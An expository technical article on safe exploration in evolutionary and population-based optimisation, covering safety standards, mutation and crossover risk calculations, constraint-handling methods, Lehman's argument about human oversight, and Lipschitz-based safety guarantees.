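# Safe exploration in evolutionary and population-based optimisation

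## Safe exploration and how evolutionary algorithms search

Evolutionary algorithms are optimisation methods loosely modelled on biological evolution. They keep a population of candidate solutions, which might be sets of parameters for a machine, robot controllers or computer programs. They make new candidates by randomly changing existing ones (mutation) and by mixing them (crossover). They then test the new candidates (evaluation) and use the scores (fitness) to choose which ones to keep (selection). Engineers use these algorithms when nobody can write down a formula for the best design and they can only find out how good a candidate is by testing it.

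Safe exploration requires a system to avoid doing serious harm while it learns. For an evolutionary algorithm, this requirement applies to every candidate it evaluates, including the many it tries once and discards. A bad candidate evaluated in a simulator only wastes computing time, but one evaluated on a physical robot or a patient can do harm before the algorithm has scored it.

### Harm while learning

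*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper mainly discusses reinforcement learning, where an agent learns which actions to take by trying them and collecting reward. It defines safe exploration as ensuring that exploratory actions don't have "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". In its running example, an office-cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

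Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective, or may have the right one but be unable to check it often enough. Safe exploration concerns a third case, in which the objective is correct but something bad happens because the system acts before it has learned enough.

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, applies the problem of safe exploration to evolutionary algorithms. If the fitness function penalises broken vases, a properly trained cleaning robot will leave vases alone. But the penalty can only influence selection after some candidate has broken a vase.

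Amodei and colleagues leave room to weigh harm against the value of what the system learns. Under Lehman's stricter definition, evolution should explore "without ever (or only very rarely)" taking catastrophic actions, which leaves much less room for this tradeoff. The stricter definition is easier to test because safety can be measured by counting unsafe events. It also matches the question of how to build agents that respect safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation, which is the question behind *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents.

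In reinforcement learning it is natural to count unsafe actions, but in evolutionary search the unit is usually a whole candidate because, as Lehman notes, fitness functions score an individual's entire evaluation and not each step within it. If a controller drives a robot well for nine minutes and the robot falls down the stairs in the tenth, that counts as one unsafe evaluation.

Designers can hard-code defences against failures they foresee. A robot helicopter, for example, can override its learned controller and climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues doubt that this will work for something like a power grid, which can fail in too many ways to list. The alternative is to treat safety as an unknown quantity that the search measures as it goes.

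### The safe optimisation problem

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, a survey of the field, gave this idea a general mathematical form. With a single safety function it reads:

maximise f(x) over all x in D, subject to s(x) ≥ h

Here x is a candidate, D is the search space, f is the fitness, s is the safety function and h is the safety threshold, which is usually a known constant. The functions f and s are unknown, so learning f(x) or s(x) requires evaluating x, and the measurement may be noisy. The difference s(x) − h is the candidate's safety margin.

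A search evaluates a sequence of candidates x₁, x₂, …, x_T and returns one of them. In safe optimisation, all T candidates must satisfy s(x_t) ≥ h.

The search also needs a safe starting point. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) call the task hopeless without any assumptions about the function, since there would be no way to choose even the first trial. They therefore assume a seed set containing at least one safe candidate, such as the current settings of a working machine or a therapy that doctors already understand well.

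A problem can have many safety functions, each with its own threshold. The safety function can also be the fitness function itself, in which case every candidate the search tries must reach a minimum score. Sometimes an unsafe trial returns no fitness value, for example when an unstable controller makes a machine shake and the operator stops the experiment. The search then has a record that the candidate failed, but not of how badly. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of methods that tune controllers with statistical models, calls this case a crash constraint.

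### Three grades of the standard

Researchers differ on how strictly s(x_t) ≥ h must hold, so calling an algorithm "safe" means little without saying which standard is meant.

The zero-failure standard allows no unsafe evaluations. It is the natural choice where a single failure could injure someone. Allmendinger and Knowles (2011), in *Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments*, point out that if any untried design could be lethal, evaluating only safe designs makes innovation impossible. To make progress under this standard, a search needs outside knowledge that links untried designs to tried ones, such as a limit on how fast the safety function can change.

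Even with such knowledge, measurements are noisy, so most formal results guarantee only that every evaluation in the run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ the user chooses beforehand. The 2015 guarantee of Sui and colleagues has this form. So does a recent one for reinforcement learning by Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, where a policy counts as safe if its expected accumulated cost stays under a set limit. They accept poor performance during learning, but the safety condition has to hold in every episode.

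The stated probability gives much weaker protection if it covers each candidate separately rather than the whole run. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization* states its crash constraint per candidate, requiring each trial's chance of success to exceed some level α. If α is 0.99 and trials are independent, the chance of completing 100 trials without a failure is only about 37%. Evolutionary runs tend to be longer than that. Allmendinger and Knowles use 30 candidates and 200 generations by default in their experiments, so a run can make 6,000 evaluations. Even at 99.9% safety per candidate, only about one such run in 400 would finish without a failure.

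Tightening the per-candidate limit can restrict exploration too much. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, compared their algorithm with a method that controls risk only step by step. To make the comparison fair, they divided an allowed failure probability of 0.1 by the 100 evaluations in the run. The step-by-step method then explored so cautiously that it failed to find the best candidate.

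The fixed-budget standard permits a set number of unsafe evaluations, after which the search must stop. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, compare it to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who falls a few times with mild consequences and learns a lot from each fall. Their algorithm adjusts how much risk it takes according to the failure budget. A reasonable budget depends on how serious a failure is. The 2021 survey by Kim and colleagues describes the crash of a resource-intensive simulation as fairly innocuous, and a relatively large budget may be acceptable in that case.

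All of these standards are stricter than requiring only the final solution to be safe, meaning s(x) ≥ h for the one candidate the search returns. A search could meet that weaker requirement even if it wrecked 99 robots before producing a safe hundredth controller.

### Safety constraints and feasibility constraints

The safety constraint s(x) ≥ h differs from most familiar constraints in optimisation, which concern feasibility, such as the bounds of an instrument's settings, physical limits or design requirements. Kim and colleagues distinguish the two types by what happens when a candidate violates them. A feasibility violation has no serious consequences, because the algorithm can discard the candidate, penalise its fitness or repair it, and can do so repeatedly using only more computation. A safety violation may break equipment or hurt someone, and it uses up one of the failures allowed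 by the search's safety budget.

A candidate can satisfy a feasibility constraint and still break a safety constraint. For example, an electric current may be well within the generator's range and still hurt the patient. Feasibility is also often easier to predict, because anyone can check a setting against the dial's limits before the trial starts, whereas the value of an unknown safety function can be observed only during or after the trial.

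The same inequality can also be a different type of constraint in different settings. "The robot must not fall over" is a feasibility constraint in a simulator and a safety constraint in the laboratory. The type of constraint affects how one should compare algorithms. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, note that in safe optimisation a user may reasonably prefer an algorithm that finds a worse solution if it makes fewer unsafe evaluations.

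They give spinal-cord stimulation as an example of a safety budget of zero. Clinicians use electrodes implanted near the spinal cord to help people with spinal injuries recover movement, and they must find which pattern of stimulation works. A bad pattern can be painful and can set back rehabilitation. In 2015 Sui and colleagues tested their method on existing records of 351 stimulations of injured rats, so the test put no animal at risk. The 2018 study included 564 live trials over ten weeks with one tetraplegic patient, who performed gripping tasks while a 32-channel electrode delivered each pattern.

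Sui and colleagues report that their algorithm chose no unsafe pattern in those trials. The algorithm builds on SafeOpt, which fits a statistical model and tries only options the model predicts are safe, so it is not an evolutionary algorithm. One patient is also a small sample, and even if the trials were independent, zero failures in 564 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 190. Still, the algorithm searched on a real patient, where no failure was acceptable.

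A stock of identical robots is different because the developers can lose some and continue the search, though the size of the stock limits how many losses they can tolerate. Allmendinger and Knowles imagine a team evolving control software for a robotic capsule that patients will swallow for internal examinations. The team has a fixed number of prototypes, sends new software to each by radio, and measures how well it works in animal trials. Some software permanently disables a capsule. Nobody can replace it, so each later generation can test one candidate fewer, and the search ends when the last capsule fails.

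Their experiments used artificial test functions and a starting stock of 30 simulated capsules. They drew 1,000 random candidates, kept the fittest 30 as the first population and set the lethal threshold at the fitness of the 250th fittest. About three in four random candidates would therefore have destroyed a capsule.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm is the best-known kind of evolutionary algorithm. Suppose one is tuning a small wheeled robot's controller, which has two settings, a speed v and a turn rate w. Fitness is v + w, so quick and nimble controllers score well. The robot tips over if the sideways force on it becomes too large, and this force grows with v × w, so the safety function is s = 20 − v × w, with a threshold of 0. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the algorithm has no access to the formulas. Fitness and safety conflict here because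 raising either setting increases fitness but reduces the safety margin.

The population starts with four safe seeds, A to D, whose scores the algorithm already has. One generation then runs as follows.

1. Parent selection. In a binary tournament the algorithm draws two candidates at random and keeps the fitter. Say that it draws A and C and keeps C, then draws B and D and keeps B. For a second pair of parents it draws A and D and keeps A, then draws B and C and keeps C.
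2. Crossover. For each setting, one child takes its value from one parent at random and the other child takes the value that is left. C and B produce the children (5, 5) and (3, 2). A and C produce (2, 5) and (3, 3).
3. Mutation. Each setting has a small chance of a random change. In this generation one change occurs, and (2, 5) becomes (2, 6).
4. Evaluation. The robot drives with each of the four new controllers, E to H. Any harm happens here.
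5. Survivor selection. The algorithm ranks parents and children together and keeps the best four of the eight.

| Candidate | Origin | v | w | Fitness | Safety function s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | seed | 2 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| B | seed | 5 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| C | seed | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| D | seed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| E | child of B and C | 5 | 5 | 10 | −5 (unsafe) |
| F | child of B and C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
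| G | child of A and C, mutated | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| H | child of A and C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Candidate E took its speed from B and its turn rate from C. Both parents were safe, but E tips the robot over. If the robot logs its score before it tips, a selection rule that ignores safety ranks E first and keeps E, C, G and B. Kim and colleagues used this kind of algorithm as the baseline in their 2022 experiments, with binary tournaments, crossover in 80% of cases and the same contest between parents and children. Allmendinger and Knowles instead bar lethal candidates from the population and shrink it by one for each, which here would leave C, G and B. They too check for lethality only after evaluating a candidate, so under either rule the robot has already tipped over.

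### One generation of an evolution strategy

Evolution strategies are a related kind of evolutionary algorithm, which usually works on real-valued settings and relies mainly on Gaussian mutation. To make a new candidate x′ from a parent x, the algorithm computes

x′ = x + σz

where z is a list of random numbers, one for each setting, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number σ is the step size. It controls how far from the parent the offspring typically land.

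The same robot now has a single parent at v = 4.0 and w = 3.0, with a fitness of 7.0 and a safety margin of 8.0. With σ = 1, the algorithm draws four random pairs and adds each to the parent to produce four offspring. The robot then drives with all four, which is again the evaluation step.

| Random draw z | Offspring (v, w) | Fitness | Safety function s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.4) | (4.6, 2.6) | 7.2 | 8.0 |
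| (−1.1, 0.3) | (2.9, 3.3) | 6.2 | 10.4 |
| (1.5, 1.2) | (5.5, 4.2) | 9.7 | −3.1 (unsafe) |
| (0.2, 0.9) | (4.2, 3.9) | 8.1 | 3.6 |

The fittest of the five candidates, including the parent, becomes the next parent. If the algorithm ignores safety, the next parent is the controller that tipped the robot over. If it discards unsafe candidates, the next parent is (4.2, 3.9), which is safe but has less than half the old parent's margin. Other evolution strategies centre the next generation on the average of the best few offspring, and may never evaluate that average itself.

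Both algorithms generate all new candidates from the old population, so a result for one candidate doesn't affect the others in the same generation. An engineer with one robot can test the candidates in turn and stop when the robot tips over. If she runs four robots at once, she can't use the first failure to prevent the other tests, and a single bad generation can exceed the safety budget.

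## Why mutation and selection alone give no safety guarantee

Selection acts only after evaluation, so it cannot prevent the harm from testing an unsafe candidate. Rejecting that candidate stops it from leaving descendants, which may reduce the number of unsafe evaluations later.

If an evolution strategy discards an unsafe offspring and keeps the same safe parent and step size, the next offspring is exactly as likely to be unsafe. In their 2021 survey, Kim and colleagues note that simple evolutionary algorithms generate highly random variation and do not estimate a candidate's safety before trying it. They suggest that this combination may explain why researchers have rarely applied these algorithms to problems with safety constraints.

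### The risk of one mutation

For Gaussian mutation, the risk of leaving the safe region has a simple formula if we assume that the region's edge is flat. Let m be the distance from a safe parent x to that edge, measured in the space of settings. This distance differs from the safety margin s(x) − h, which has the units of the safety function.

The offspring is x′ = x + σz. Only the part of the step that points straight at the boundary matters, because moving parallel to a flat boundary doesn't bring the candidate any closer. The Gaussian distribution has the same shape in every direction, so this part equals σu, where u is a single standard normal number, however many settings the candidate has. The offspring is unsafe when σu is greater than m, so

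P(unsafe) = P(u > m/σ) = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below a. Chotard, Auger and Hansen (2014), in *Markov Chain Analysis of Evolution Strategies on a Linear Constraint Optimization Problem*, prove the matching result that an offspring satisfies a linear constraint with probability Φ(m/σ).

| Distance m to the boundary | Chance that one offspring is unsafe | Expected unsafe evaluations in 1,000 | Chance that all 1,000 are safe |
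|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 | practically zero |
| 1σ | 15.9% | 159 | practically zero |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 23 | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 3σ | 0.135% | 1.35 | 26% |
| 4.3σ | 0.0009% | 0.009 | 99.1% |

The table assumes that the parent stays at the same distance throughout. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 evaluations, the risk per offspring must be no more than about 1 in 100,000, which requires an m of about 4.3σ. For a million evaluations, m must be about 5.6σ.

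In many problems the best safe candidate lies on the boundary, such as the strongest dose a patient can tolerate. As the search approaches it, m falls to zero, so σ must too. The approach can still be quick. If fitness rises straight towards the boundary and each generation has ten offspring, the best of the ten lands on average 1.54σ closer to the boundary than the parent, which is 36% of the remaining distance when σ = m/4.3. After ten generations, about 1% of the original distance would remain.

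This schedule depends on m, but the algorithm has no measurement of m. It can measure the safety margin, but converting that margin into a distance requires a limit on how fast the safety function can change, which a Lipschitz constant provides.

Ordinary rules instead adjust the step size σ according to progress. Maesani and Floreano describe a common one in *Viability Principles for Constrained Optimization Using a (1+1)-CMA-ES*: σ grows when more than 2/11 of recent offspring are successful and shrinks when fewer are. Suppose again that fitness rises straight towards the boundary, and that unsafe offspring count as failures. An offspring then succeeds if it lands closer to the boundary than its parent without crossing it, which has probability Φ(m/σ) − ½. This equals 2/11 when m is about 0.47σ. The rule then stops changing σ, and about 32% of offspring are unsafe.

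A single flat boundary is also a fairly mild case. If a candidate has 100 settings, each with its own limit, and the parent is 2σ from every limit, an offspring stays within all of them only about 10% of the time.

### Mutation that can reach every string

Many evolutionary algorithms work on strings of bits. The simplest is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which *Drift Analysis with Fitness Levels for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (2023) uses as its basic example. It has one parent of n bits, makes one offspring by flipping each bit independently with probability 1/n, and keeps the better of the two. The chance that mutation turns the parent into one particular string that differs from it in k places is

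(1/n)^k × (1 − 1/n)^(n − k)

This probability is positive for every string when n is above 1. With ten bits, it is 3.9% for a given string one flip away and 1 in 10 billion for the string that differs in every bit.

Convergence proofs use the property that variation can reach any solution with non-zero probability. *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) gives a theorem that combines this property with elitism, which means that the algorithm never loses the best candidate it has found. The first condition ensures that the search eventually reaches a global optimum, and elitism ensures that the algorithm keeps it.

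A quantitative version appears in *A New Scope and Domain Measure Comparison Method for Global Convergence Analysis* (2025), which takes it from earlier work by Rudolph. If every generation has at least a probability δ of hitting a target set, whatever the current population, then the probability of hitting it within t generations is at least 1 − (1 − δ)^t, which approaches 1 as t grows.

The same calculation applies when the target is an unsafe string, so the probability that the search evaluates that string also approaches 1. The property that guarantees success in the limit therefore also guarantees a violation in the limit if any unsafe string exists. An algorithm that keeps running with this kind of mutation and evaluates every offspring can't meet the zero-failure standard.

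In a finite run, however, the risk depends on where the unsafe strings are. A run of 6,000 evaluations will almost never generate a string that has a 1 in 10 billion chance of appearing at each evaluation. But if a ten-bit parent has just one unsafe neighbour and remains the parent for 100 generations, the algorithm has a 98% chance of trying that neighbour.

Convergence also doesn't require such wide-ranging mutation. *Estimate Hitting Time by Hitting Probability for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) assumes only that the search reaches the optimal set with probability 1 from any starting point. In principle, a search could reach that set through safe candidates alone, but designing a variation operator that never leaves the safe set would require knowing in advance which candidates are safe.

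Gaussian mutation with a fixed σ has the same problem, since it can reach any region with positive volume. The expected number of unsafe evaluations is the sum of Φ(−m/σ) over all offspring, so it stays finite even in an endless run if σ shrinks fast enough relative to m.

An evolutionary search can get stuck if its steps shrink too fast. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) proves that this can happen at certain non-optimal points. At such a point, each failure reduces the step size by a constant factor, and smaller steps are less likely to find an improvement. If that chance falls quickly enough, the chances of success on all future steps add up to a finite total. A small enough initial step makes this total arbitrarily small, say 1%. With probability at least 99%, the strategy then never finds an improvement and converges to the non-optimal point.

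### Crossover of two safe parents

Crossover alone produced candidate E, the unsafe controller in the genetic algorithm example. It can also produce an unsafe child from safe parents when the limit is a simple sum. Suppose a treatment combines two drugs and is safe as long as the doses sum to no more than 1.5. The treatments (0, 1) and (1, 0) are both safe. A child that takes its first dose from the second parent and its second dose from the first is (1, 1), and its sum of 2 exceeds the limit.

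Reducing the mutation step size σ doesn't make crossover safe, because the size of the jump depends on how far apart the parents are. If the safe region is a disc and the algorithm picks two parents at random from it, a child that takes one setting from each parent lands outside the disc about 9.5% of the time. This risk falls as the population converges and the parents become more alike. It arises because the settings interact. If each setting had its own separate limit, every value inherited from a safe parent would already be within that limit.

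Some algorithms average the parents instead of swapping their settings. Averaging the two treatments gives (0.5, 0.5), which is safe. The average of two safe parents is always safe when the safe region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two safe candidates stays inside it. The safe region is not convex for the wheeled robot in the earlier example, which tips over when v × w exceeds 20. The controllers (10, 1) and (1, 10) are both safe, but their average, (5.5, 5.5), has a product of about 30.

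### Compatible and conflicting safety functions

Selection can make later generations safer or more dangerous, depending on how fitness relates to safety. Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2026) constructed both cases in *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space*, using strings of d bits and fitness functions that are highest when every bit is 1.

- In the compatible case, the second half of the string must contain at least d/4 ones. Adding ones there raises fitness and makes the string safer.
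- In the conflicting case, the last quarter of the string may contain at most d/8 ones. Adding ones there raises fitness and brings the string closer to violating the constraint.

They round these numbers down. With 50 bits, the compatible rule requires at least 12 ones among the last 25 bits, and the conflicting rule allows at most 6 ones among the last 12.

Suppose fitness is the number of ones, and a search that has found the best safe string keeps mutating it by flipping each bit with probability 1/50. In the compatible case, the best string is all ones, and an offspring is unsafe only if at least 14 of its last 25 bits flip at once, which practically never happens. In the conflicting case, the best string is exactly at the limit, and about 10% of its offspring are unsafe. The steps can't be made smaller, because a mutation can't flip less than one bit, and lowering the mutation rate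 mostly produces more exact copies of the parent.

Uchida and colleagues included a baseline with ordinary constraint handling in their experiments. It keeps a probability for each bit, draws two new strings at a time, and shifts the probabilities towards the better one, always ranking a safe string above an unsafe one. Each run started from ten safe seeds and stopped if it reached 100 unsafe evaluations. In the conflicting setting, the baseline reached that cap on three of the four fitness functions and also failed to search safely on the fourth.

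A compatible safety function helped only on some problems. When fitness was the number of ones, the baseline made unsafe evaluations early in the run and then largely stopped. Another fitness function gave each bit twice the weight of the next, so the first bit of a 50-bit string was worth 2^49 and the last was worth 1. With this function, the baseline used up all 100 unsafe evaluations on strings of 25 and 50 bits, even though the best string was safe. The safety constraint applied to the last bits, but the first few bits decided nearly every comparison between two safe strings, so selection put little pressure on the last bits to become 1.

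Fitness and safety are most compatible when they are the same quantity, as in the 2022 benchmark by Kim and colleagues, where a candidate was unsafe if its fitness fell below a threshold. Selection for fitness then also moves the population away from unsafe candidates, which may partly explain their finding that an evolutionary algorithm with no safety mechanism "did not perform that badly". The algorithm still made unsafe evaluations, and on their simplest test function it made more with ten safe seeds than with two, because they set the population size equal to the number of seeds and the larger population explored more widely.

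### Ordinary constraint handling

Researchers have developed many ways to handle constraints in evolutionary algorithms, mostly feasibility constraints. The table below shows how six common methods would treat candidate E, which had a fitness of 10 and a safety function value of −5. The penalty weights and temporary limits are invented.

| Method | Treatment of the unsafe controller | Does the robot have to try it? |
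|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Subtracts a multiple of the violation from fitness. A weight of 1 gives a score of 5. A weight of 0.1 gives 9.5, still the best in the population. | Yes |
| Death penalty | Gives it the worst possible score. | Yes, unless a known formula gives the safety function |
| Repair | Moves it to the nearest safe controller, about (4.47, 4.47). | Yes, unless the boundary is known |
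| Feasibility ranking | Ranks it below all seven safe candidates. | Yes |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Charges 0.2 per unit of violation plus 0.05 times the violation squared, for a score of 7.75, then raises the price. | Yes |
| Viability boundaries | Keeps it while the temporary limit is −10, then tightens the limit to −7.5. | Yes |

Penalty methods have some of the clearest convergence results. *A Merit Function Approach for Evolution Strategies* (Diouane, 2018) separates relaxable constraints, which the search may violate during the run, from unrelaxable ones, which must always hold. For relaxable constraints, the algorithm minimises a merit function, which is the objective plus a constant multiple of the total violation. It accepts a new centre for the population only if the merit function, or in some cases the violation itself, decreases by at least an amount that depends on the step size.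 Otherwise it reduces the step size.

If the steps stayed above some fixed size, every success would lower the merit function by at least a fixed amount, and the function would eventually fall below its lowest possible value. So the step size must go to zero along some sequence of iterations. Diouane uses this to prove convergence to stationary points, where no small feasible move gives a first-order improvement. The result is called "global" because it holds from any allowed starting point, but it doesn't guarantee that the search finds the global optimum. It also doesn't limit how many offspring violate the relaxable constraints before the search converges.

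Unrelaxable constraints seem much closer to safety constraints than relaxable ones do. Diouane handles them with a death penalty, or extreme barrier, which sets the objective to infinity outside the allowed region. The convergence guarantee is again for stationary points. The accepted centres of the population stay inside the allowed region, but individual offspring can fall outside it and receive the infinite score.

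This causes no harm in Diouane's setting, where the unrelaxable constraints are typically bounds or linear inequalities that a computer can check before running the candidate. When the safety function is unknown, the algorithm must run a candidate to find out whether the death penalty applies. The proof's shrinking step sizes don't solve this, because the risk depends on σ relative to the distance m, and both may be going to zero.

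A related method, resampling, draws again until it finds a feasible offspring. Chotard and colleagues study it on a linear objective that can improve forever, with one linear constraint. They prove that with a constant step size the strategy keeps improving at a constant rate. They report that in earlier analyses, strategies with adaptive step sizes could stall near the constraint unless their internal parameters met certain requirements. Resampling avoids evaluating the objective of infeasible candidates, but it too needs a way to check the constraint first. At the boundary, half of the draws are infeasible on average.

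Repair replaces an infeasible candidate with a nearby feasible one. Diouane gives projections for bounds and linear constraints, with the same guarantee of convergence to stationary points. If the boundary is known, repair prevents every violation. Other methods learn the boundary from data, such as one described by Maesani and Floreano that fits a model of linear constraints, predicts which candidates are feasible, and repairs those that turn out not to be. This saves constraint evaluations, but a candidate wrongly predicted to be feasible still violates the constraints. Repair is therefore useful for safe optimisation only when the algorithm has a reliable estimate of the safe region before the trial.

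Feasibility ranking compares feasible candidates by fitness and infeasible ones by total violation, and it places every feasible candidate above every infeasible one. Uchida and colleagues used it in their baseline. The limit argument for elitist algorithms applies on a finite search space. If mutation can reach every string, the algorithm eventually finds the best safe string and never replaces it with a worse one, but by the same argument it also eventually tries every unsafe string.

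**Augmented Lagrangian.** An augmented Lagrangian method charges the search for violating a constraint and adjusts the price as it goes. If g(x) is the amount by which a candidate exceeds the limit, then near the boundary the method minimises

f(x) + γg(x) + (ω/2)g(x)²

where f is the objective, γ is the adjustable price and ω is the weight of the quadratic penalty. The price rises when the search violates the constraint and falls when it has room to spare. A good price makes the constrained optimum attractive from both sides of the boundary, so the population gathers around it. With Gaussian mutation centred on a flat boundary, half of the candidates are then unsafe.

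*Augmented lagrangian constraint handling for CMA-ES* (2016) combines this method with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts both the shape and size of its mutation distribution. In experiments on test functions with one linear constraint, the algorithm converged linearly, meaning that the error shrank by a roughly constant factor per iteration, but this result was observed rather than proved. *Hybrid Augmented Lagrangian Method for General Constrained Optimization via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2026) tested the approach with several population-based optimisers. The tests tracked constraint violation over each run, but counted a run as successful if it met the convergence criteria at least once, regardless of how many violations occurred along the way.

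Maesani and Floreano's algorithm starts with viability boundaries loose enough to admit the initial candidates and tightens them during the search until they match the real constraints. If the initial candidates are infeasible, the algorithm therefore uses infeasible candidates as parents by design. When a mutation step violates a boundary, the algorithm also reduces the variance of future mutations in that direction.

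This improves on simply discarding the failure, because the next offspring is less likely to fail in the same way. It works poorly in the conflicting case, where moving towards the optimum also moves the search towards the violation. Maesani and Floreano suspect that this explains their weakest result, on a test problem with one linear constraint. There the median run started from a feasible candidate and used 812 constraint evaluations and 520 objective evaluations. They don't report how many offspring were infeasible, but it would be about 36% if the algorithm skipped the objective evaluation for those that failed the constraint check.

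Arampatzis, Wälchli and colleagues extended the idea to larger populations in *(µ, λ)-CCMA-ES for Constrained Optimization with an Application in Pharmacodynamics* (2019). Their algorithm uses each violating sample to estimate the direction of the boundary, narrows the mutation distribution in that direction, and draws again until the whole population is feasible. They recommend it for problems where checking a constraint takes much less computation than evaluating the objective. Their application was one such problem. They used a mathematical model to search for tumour treatment schedules under toxicity limits, so a toxic schedule harmed nobody.

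Neither paper offers a convergence proof. Arampatzis and colleagues show how the relaxed limits can make the population converge prematurely, before it reaches the feasible region. To prevent this, they use only two offspring at a time until the centre of the population is feasible. On three benchmark problems, the algorithm still missed the global minimum in some runs.

### Lehman's argument about mutation and oversight

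Lehman argues informally that even if a controller behaves safely, there is no guarantee that an arbitrary mutation of it will. For example, a robot that learned to walk in a simulator might need fine-tuning in the real world, and any of the small changes tried along the way could make it fall. Lehman adds that in some robotics tasks most mutations lead to degenerate and possibly damaging behaviour.

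The calculations above support the claim that there is no safety guarantee. They also suggest that in fragile tasks, where most mutations are harmful, the controller must be close to failure in many directions at once, as in the example with 100 separate limits. With a single flat boundary, at most half of a safe parent's offspring are unsafe.

Lehman then argues that safe exploration may be impossible without some form of human oversight, because learning what is unsafe seems to require one of three things:

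- an accurate model of the world that can reliably identify catastrophes
- labelled data covering all possible causes of unsafe situations
- experience in the task under an overseer who prevents unsafe actions

The first two take extensive knowledge of the domain and the third takes direct human intervention.

This list is too demanding if read literally. In the spinal stimulation trials by Sui and colleagues, the algorithm had a safe starting point, a measured safety function with a threshold, and an assumption that similar stimulation patterns have similar effects. It had no full model of the patient or catalogue of every harmful pattern. One could call this a very limited world model, which restricts how suddenly a catastrophe can occur without describing the catastrophes themselves.

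Lehman's broader point still holds, because people have to choose what to measure, set the threshold and provide the first safe candidate. If the safety function for a cleaning robot measures only collisions with people, statistical care won't stop it from breaking a vase. Human oversight doesn't require a person to watch every trial, but the search can't gain the necessary knowledge through mutation and selection without first making mistakes.

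Lehman also suggests using existing evolutionary methods to make those mistakes rarer. Some find regions of the search space where candidates tolerate mutation well. Others adapt the variation operators or keep changes to a controller's behaviour small, for instance by scaling mutations according to their effect on a neural network's outputs. Researchers developed these methods for other purposes, but the methods might also make safe parents more likely to have safe children. Lehman explicitly assumes that larger changes in behaviour are more likely to be degenerate.

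A more robust representation increases m/σ in the risk formula. If it halves the effect of each mutation, a parent 2σ from the boundary is effectively 4σ from it, and the risk per offspring falls about 700-fold, from 2.3% to 0.003%. The chance of at least one unsafe evaluation in 1,000 is still about 3%, which might be acceptable for a cheap robot but not for a patient.

The reduction also lasts only while the parent stays far from the boundary. With a conflicting safety function, selection favours offspring closer to danger, so each success removes some of the distance that robustness had gained. Near the boundary, Lehman's assumption offers little protection because even a small change in behaviour can tip the robot over.

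It is also hard to find robust candidates safely. The most direct test is to mutate a candidate many times and see how the mutants behave. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but on a physical robot each mutant is another evaluation that could be unsafe.

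## What can be proved about safe search, and under which assumptions

Mutation doesn't distinguish safe candidates from unsafe ones, so any guarantee has to rest on information that the search has before each trial.

### Why a guarantee needs an assumption

If a search has only some safe seeds and exact measurements of their safety, an algorithm can guarantee safety only by repeating those seeds. The measurements would be the same whether every other candidate were safe or every other candidate were unsafe, so the algorithm would behave identically in both cases until it tried something new. In the second case, that trial would be unsafe.

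Choosing candidates at random doesn't make exploration safe when the safety function could be anything. Suppose that in one case every candidate is safe, and in another only the seeds are, meaning the candidates already known to be safe. If the algorithm tries a candidate outside the seeds with probability p in the first case, it does so with the same probability in the second, where this always causes a violation. So an algorithm whose failure probability is at most δ for every possible safety function can try new candidates with probability at most δ, even when all of them are safe. More safe trials wouldn't change this, because the same argument applies with those trials counted as seeds.

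The search needs a numerical limit on how quickly the safety function can change. Assuming that the function is continuous is not enough, because a continuous function can fall below the threshold and recover between any two tried candidates.

### The Lipschitz rule

A Lipschitz constant L is such a number. It means that |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′) for every pair of candidates, where d is the distance between them. If x is safe with a margin of a = s(x) − h, then for any other candidate x′

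s(x′) ≥ s(x) − L·d(x, x′) = h + a − L·d(x, x′)

The right-hand side is at least h whenever d(x, x′) ≤ a/L. One safe trial therefore proves that every candidate within distance a/L is safe. The radius a/L is also a lower bound on m, the distance to the boundary in the mutation risk formula.

For example, suppose a machine has one setting x between −3 and 3, and is safe as long as x² is no more than 4. Because 4 is an upper limit, the margin is 4 − x², which is 3 at the safe seed x = 1. The slope of x² is 2x, which reaches its largest magnitude at the ends of the range, so L = 6. The radius is 3/6 = 0.5, and the rule admits settings from 0.5 to 1.5, all of which are safe.

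Suppose an engineer measures the slope near the seed, gets 2, and uses that as L. The radius becomes 1.5 and the rule admits settings up to 2.5, where x² is 6.25. The measurement is correct, but the function gets steeper further from the seed, and measurements near the seed don't reveal this. Safe CMA-ES and safe ASNG, two recent evolutionary algorithms, estimate L from candidates they have already tried, so they can make the same error.

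Overestimating the Lipschitz constant L is safe but slows the search. With L = 6, the search can try 1.5, find a margin of 1.75, and extend the certified region to 1.79. After three more trials, each at the new edge, the region reaches 1.99. With L = 60, reaching 1.99 takes about 70 trials.

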